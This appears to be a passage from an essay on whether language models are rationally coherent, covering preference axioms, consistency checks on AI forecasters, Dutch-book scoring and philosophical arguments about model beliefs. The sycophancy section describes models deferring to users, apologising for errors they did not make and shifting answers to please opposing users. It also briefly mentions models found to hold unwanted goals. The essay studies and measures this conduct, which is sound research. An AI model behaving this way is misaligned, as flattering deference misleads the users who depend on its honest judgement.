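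The researchers looked more closely at Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba. In thinking mode, it followed expected winnings almost exactly when it knew the odds. When offered a bet at even odds and a bet of equal expected value at unknown odds, it strongly favoured the even odds. People who would rather bet on a coin they know is fair show the same preference, and Gilboa and his co-authors declined to call them irrational. The model also stopped gambling altogether when prompted to simulate mild fear, which is harder to defend.

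*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) scores models on six axioms, with 1 meaning full compliance. Transitivity scores run from 0.957 for Qwen 3 (8B) to 1.000 for Meta's Llama 3.1 (70B) and the OpenAI models in the sample. The models do worst on the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that an agent's preference between two options not depend on what else is on the menu. Google's Gemma 4 scores 0.122 and Qwen 3 (14B) scores 0.322.

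Both models strongly tend to choose an option because of its position or label, even when the options are nearly identical. Nobody defends choosing a lottery because it came first on the list, so this is a much clearer fault than choosing A and D in the Allais problem. But the fault may not be in the model's preferences, since a model with this bias could have orderly preferences that the questions don't reveal.

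All these tests treat a model as one agent, and that is open to question. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the economic theory behind many of the tests presumes a single agent, and that the results for language models change with the prompt, the version and the subject. Suppose a model answers each question in the manner of one of three shoppers, picked at random:

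- The first prefers apples to bananas and bananas to cherries.
- The second prefers bananas to cherries and cherries to apples.
- The third prefers cherries to apples and apples to bananas.

Each shopper's preferences are transitive. But over many questions, the model will pick apples over bananas, bananas over cherries, and cherries over apples, each two thirds of the time. A tester who pools the answers will find a cycle.

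The economist Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, recommends giving the model one role, such as a weather forecaster, and looking for violations only within that role. He cites a study in which assigning expert roles to models made their choices substantially less consistent. He would still count it as a violation if a model changed its answer within a role when someone reworded the question. This limit seems reasonable, since two forecasters can disagree without either being irrational, but a single forecaster shouldn't give the same event different odds because it was described in different words.

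Another question is how consistent a model needs to be. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) finds large inconsistencies when models are asked for the same preferences in different ways, but notes that people are inconsistent too. A company that uses a model in place of customer surveys needs the model to be at least as consistent as its customers.

A model could satisfy every axiom of expected utility theory and still have terrible goals. Andrews explains that satisfying the axioms only guarantees that *some* set of probabilities and utilities fits the model's choices. He cites Mazeika and colleagues, who found that larger models mostly satisfied the axioms but sometimes had goals that few people would want them to have. He adds that this finding is in dispute because later tests found a good deal of incoherence. Armstrong and Mindermann also proved that choices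 alone cannot establish which goals a model has.

### Finding errors without an answer key

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, tested AI systems on questions whose answers nobody can check, either because the system is better than any human or because the answer lies in the future. They used questions whose true answers must be related in a known way, and looked at whether the system's answers were related in that way too. Suppose that before the 2026 World Cup a model gave Argentina a 50% chance of winning. It should then have given Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If it gave 40%, at least one of the forecasts was wrong, though the conflict alone wouldn't show which.

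They tried the method on Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess better than any human. Rotating or mirroring a board without pawns or castling doesn't change who is winning. Yet in 0.6% of 200,000 such positions, doing so changed Leela's evaluation by more than 0.25 on a scale from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). In one case, the player's estimated chance of winning changed drastically. Judged by whether it wins games, Leela is superb, but it still misjudges individual positions in ways a beginner can recognise.

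Fluri and colleagues also asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 to forecast events. The table shows how often the answers conflicted badly (by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1).

| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4, told to answer the opposite question too |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation | 52.6% | 10.9% | 2.9% |
| The same event in other words | 30.8% | 12.5% | 17.3% |
| Records and totals over time | 42.0% | 16.0% | Not tested |
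| Bayes' theorem | 68.6% | 58.8% | 68.6% |

The last column comes from an attempt to make GPT-4 more consistent. The attempt worked on the check it targeted, but the model did slightly worse when the researchers reworded the questions. The apparent decline on Bayes' theorem could be due to chance, since that check used only 51 sets of questions. These models are now old, and newer ones may do much better, but fixing one kind of inconsistency still need not fix the others.

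In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) extended the method to ten checks and measured every failure by how much money a trader could make from it. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.70 that a law will pass and, when asked separately, 0.45 that it won't. One bet pays $1 if the law passes, and another pays $1 if it doesn't. A model that treats its own probabilities as fair prices will pay $0.70 for the first and $0.45 for the second.

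| | Law passes | Law doesn't pass |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of both bets | $1.15 | $1.15 |
| Payment from the first bet | $1.00 | $0 |
| Payment from the second bet | $0 | $1.00 |
| Result for the model | −$0.15 | −$0.15 |

Exactly one of the bets will pay, so the model loses 15 cents whatever happens. Philosophers call a set of bets like this a *Dutch book*. If the two probabilities had added up to less than 1, the trader would have bought both bets from the model instead of selling them. Bruno de Finetti proved that someone can make a Dutch book against a set of probabilities if and only if the set breaks the laws of probability. Andrews therefore proposes scoring incoherence by the size of the guaranteed loss.

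Paleka and colleagues use a formula that counts conflicts near 0 and 1 more heavily. If p is the model's probability for an event and q its probability for the negation, the score is

−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

For answers of 0.70 and 0.45, the score is about 0.024. A score of 0.01 or more counts as a failure, which is roughly the score for 0.50 and 0.60. Answers of 0.89 and 0.01 also miss a total of 1 by 0.10, but their score is 0.057. The higher score makes sense because one answer gives the event a 1% chance of not happening, while the other implies an 11% chance. By this measure, o1-mini, a 2024 OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, failed the negation check on more than half of the questions.

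### How far consistency predicts accuracy

Paleka and colleagues then compared consistency with accuracy, using questions about events that happened after the models' training data ended. They measured accuracy by the Brier score. On all ten checks together, the correlation between inconsistency and inaccuracy was between 0.49 and 0.85, depending on the questions and the measure of inconsistency. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rose exactly in step, and 0 that they had no such relation.)

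Correlations for single checks varied much more. The most useful check required that the probability of A, multiplied by the probability of B given A, equal the probability of both. Violations of it had a correlation with inaccuracy as high as 0.92. On questions drawn from news articles, the trading measure for the negation check had a correlation of −0.36, so models that contradicted themselves more about negation tended to be slightly more accurate. Paleka and colleagues tested only a limited set of forecasters and left out any that did worse than answering 50% every time. Some of the correlation presumably arises because more capable models are both more consistent and more accurate.

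If inconsistency caused inaccuracy, removing it should make forecasts more accurate. The researchers built a program that prompted GPT-4o-mini with related questions and adjusted its forecasts to remove the conflicts. The forecasts became more consistent on the checks the program targeted, but not reliably more accurate. This may seem to contradict the accuracy-dominance argument, according to which correcting incoherent probabilities lowers the total penalty whatever happens.

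The example of the law shows why it doesn't. Subtracting 0.075 from each probability gives 0.625 and 0.375, which lowers the total penalty by about 0.011 whether or not the law passes. But this small improvement is guaranteed only for the two forecasts together. If the law passes, the penalty for the first forecast alone rises from 0.09 to 0.14, so somebody who only asked whether the law would pass would have been better off with the inconsistent model.

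The evidence for an effect in the other direction is better. Andrews cites a 2025 study by Chandak and colleagues, who trained a forecasting model with rewards based on how events turned out. The model became more consistent on Paleka and colleagues' checks, although the training had not targeted consistency.

A model can also pass the checks when its answers are uninformative or inaccurate. One that answers 50% to every question will never contradict itself about an event and its negation, or about two wordings of the same question. Another might give a probability of 0.95 to a false statement and 0.05 to its negation, as Victor would if he turned out to be healthy. Small or simple models are not always the least consistent. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) translates models' answers to moral questions into formal logic and looks for contradictions, such as calling equal distribution obligatory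 in one answer and allowing departures from it in another. The smallest model, Mistral, contradicted itself in only one type of case.

### Whether a model would stand by its choices

The consistency checks use rules that the researchers chose. To apply the self-endorsement standard, someone would have to find out which rules the model accepts. Gilboa thought his test might be hard to apply to computer programs, but anyone can now explain an axiom to a chatbot and read its reply. He also suggests in a footnote that researchers can sometimes detect regret in behaviour by repeating a decision after the explanation and seeing whether the choice changes, which is easy to do with a model.

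It is much harder to know what a changed answer means. Models learn from text in which people often apologise when corrected, and developers train them further on ratings from people, who may like being agreed with. A model might therefore write that it made a mistake whether or not it did. Researchers call this tendency to go along with the user *sycophancy*.

Experiments on factual questions suggest that the problem is serious. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, 2025) studied Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview, and found that the models became more confident in an answer because they had already chosen it, which made them slow to change it. They also gave much more weight to advice that contradicted them than to advice that agreed with them, a pattern that does not fit Bayes' theorem. In a version of Gilboa's test, the first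 bias could lead a model to keep a choice that violated an axiom it would otherwise accept, and the second could lead it to abandon a good choice.

Taking the user's approval out of the experiment may not solve this problem. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) finds that models also revise their answers for sources other than the user, and revise more when a claim looks better supported. They defer to users even when no approval is at stake. Some of the internal components responsible for this deference also help models use new information in general. On this account, a sycophantic model gives bare assertions too much weight as evidence, and training it to ignore users could make it worse at learning from them.

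Researchers have found ways to measure deference separately. *Pander Score* (2026) keeps the statement fixed, varies the user's apparent opinion, and measures how far the model's expressed confidence follows that opinion. *BASIL* (2025) compares a model's revisions with those implied by Bayes' theorem and the model's other estimates, so it can detect sycophancy without needing the right answer. An experiment on axioms could use parts of both methods and of the experiments on people.

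| Change to the experiment | If the model accepts the axiom | If the model defers |
|---|---|---|
| Argue equally well for the opposite rule | It keeps its choices | It revises them to fit the opposite rule |
| Criticise choices that already fit the axiom | It keeps them | It changes them |
| Have the user say that the axiom is silly | It still follows the axiom | It stops following it |
| Attribute the same argument to a textbook, a stranger or nobody | Its revisions stay the same | Its revisions depend on the source |
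| Pose new choices of the same kind, without any prompting | It applies the axiom to them | It returns to its old pattern |

The first change adapts the control axioms from the Ohio experiment, so revisions would count in an axiom's favour only if the model made more revisions to fit the axiom than to fit its opposite. A researcher could also hide the model's original choice from it, as Kumaran did, so that seeing the choice would not make the model more likely to keep it.

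No single comparison would be decisive. A model that trusts a textbook more than a stranger might be sensible, and a model that fails to apply an axiom to new choices might accept the axiom but, like many people, be bad at applying it. But if all five comparisons pointed the same way, it would be hard to explain the revisions as mere deference.

Even then, it is unclear what entity would have endorsed the axiom. When Savage changed his mind, he presumably went on seeing the Allais problem in the new way. An explanation given to a chatbot normally affects only the rest of that conversation. The next user's conversation starts without it, and the model may make the original choice again. We could say that the model has no settled view. We could also say that each conversation involves a separate agent, but then the agent that regrets a choice exists only as long as the chat.

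Another approach compares a model's decisions with its own estimates, without arguing with it. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asks models to estimate their chance of success at a task and to decide whether to accept a contract for it. Suppose a contract pays $1 for success and costs $1 for failure. A model that maximizes expected profit should accept if its estimate is above 50%, and a cautious model might set its threshold at 70%. But if a model accepts a contract at 40% and turns down an otherwise identical one at 60%, no such threshold fits both decisions.

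The test also finds the utility function that best fits each model's decisions. In every case, utility rises with money, as it should for a profit-seeking agent. Because the test calculates expectations from the model's own estimates, even a very overconfident model can pass. This makes the test similar to Scanlon's idea of irrationality as a conflict with one's own judgements, though the researchers, not the model, supplied the rule that decisions should fit estimates.

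### Whether norms of coherence apply to language models

A toaster is not rational, but nobody would accuse it of being irrational. Hofweber and colleagues call things like toasters *arational*, meaning that the norms of rationality don't apply to them. They argue that some language models are arational too, while others can be irrational in the way that people can. The argument runs roughly as follows:

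1. The norms of coherence for beliefs apply only to something that has beliefs.
2. A belief is defective if it is false. Other mental states are not like this. Someone who imagines being a head chef has made no mistake if she isn't one.
3. The inner states of a model that has only learned to predict text are supposed to help it predict text. A false picture of the world would not be defective if it did this well.
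4. So such a model has no beliefs, and contradictions in what it writes don't make it irrational.
5. If developers then train the model to be truthful, its inner states acquire the further function of being true, and they may become beliefs.
6. Truths never contradict each other, so states that are supposed to be true are also supposed to be consistent.

The argument assumes that a model's inner states represent the world. Many people dispute this, but Hofweber and colleagues assume it without arguing for it. To extend the argument to probabilities, they rely on Joyce's argument from accuracy dominance. They also need a way to determine how strongly a model believes a statement, since the probabilities inside a language model concern the next word, not whether a statement is true.

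Their proposal is to ask the model whether the statement is the case and compare the probability of its agreeing with the probability of its disagreeing:

credence = P(agrees) / (P(agrees) + P(disagrees))

Suppose that when someone asks whether a law will pass, a model has a 42% chance of answering yes, an 18% chance of answering no and a 40% chance of avoiding the question. Its credence that the law will pass is 0.42/0.60, or 0.70. When someone asks whether the law will fail to pass, the model has a 27% chance of answering yes and a 33% chance of answering no, so its credence that the law won't pass is 0.45. If the model paid 70 cents and 45 cents for $1 bets on the two outcomes, it would lose 15 cents whatever happened. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that the formula would give wrong results for a model that could lie, because it measures only what the model would answer.

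They raise an objection to the fifth step themselves. People who rate a model's answers reward what they *believe* to be true, so the training may give the model's states the function of matching human opinion. They compare this to the worry that our senses connect us only to how things appear, which seldom leads anyone to deny that people have beliefs. This is a fair reply about mistaken raters, but it works less well if raters also reward agreement. Pleasing the user might then be one function of the model's states, and they would be fulfilling it when the model contradicted itself to please two users with opposite opinions.

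A truthful model is also hard to judge because it still predicts text, and the text it learned from is full of contradictions. Its inconsistent answers may be failures of coherence or accurate reflections of its training data. To separate the two, Hofweber and several co-authors trained a new model on partly artificial text in which they controlled the number of contradictions. They report that the model's probabilities tracked how incoherent the text was, and take this largely as a sign that rational norms affect models. But a model that only learned its text would presumably show the same pattern, and by their own account such a model is arational.

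Others, such as Tan and colleagues (2025), whose work Andrews mentions, dispute that theories of rational choice are a suitable basis for understanding language models. A developer who only wants reliable forecasts can remain neutral on this. Probabilities of 0.70 and 0.45 can't both be accurate estimates, and whoever bets on them will lose money, even if the concept of irrationality doesn't apply to the program that produced them.

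Hofweber and colleagues are more cautious about norms for *changing* beliefs. They argued in 2024 that Bayes' theorem did not yet apply to language models as a rule for revising beliefs, because it was unclear what would count as evidence for a system that can't perceive the world. This is now hard to accept, because people routinely give models documents to read during a conversation, and models revise their answers more when a claim looks better supported. If a model reads Nora's test result and a report of how rare the disease is, and still answers 95%, its inability to perceive the world doesn't seem to affect whether it has misused the evidence.
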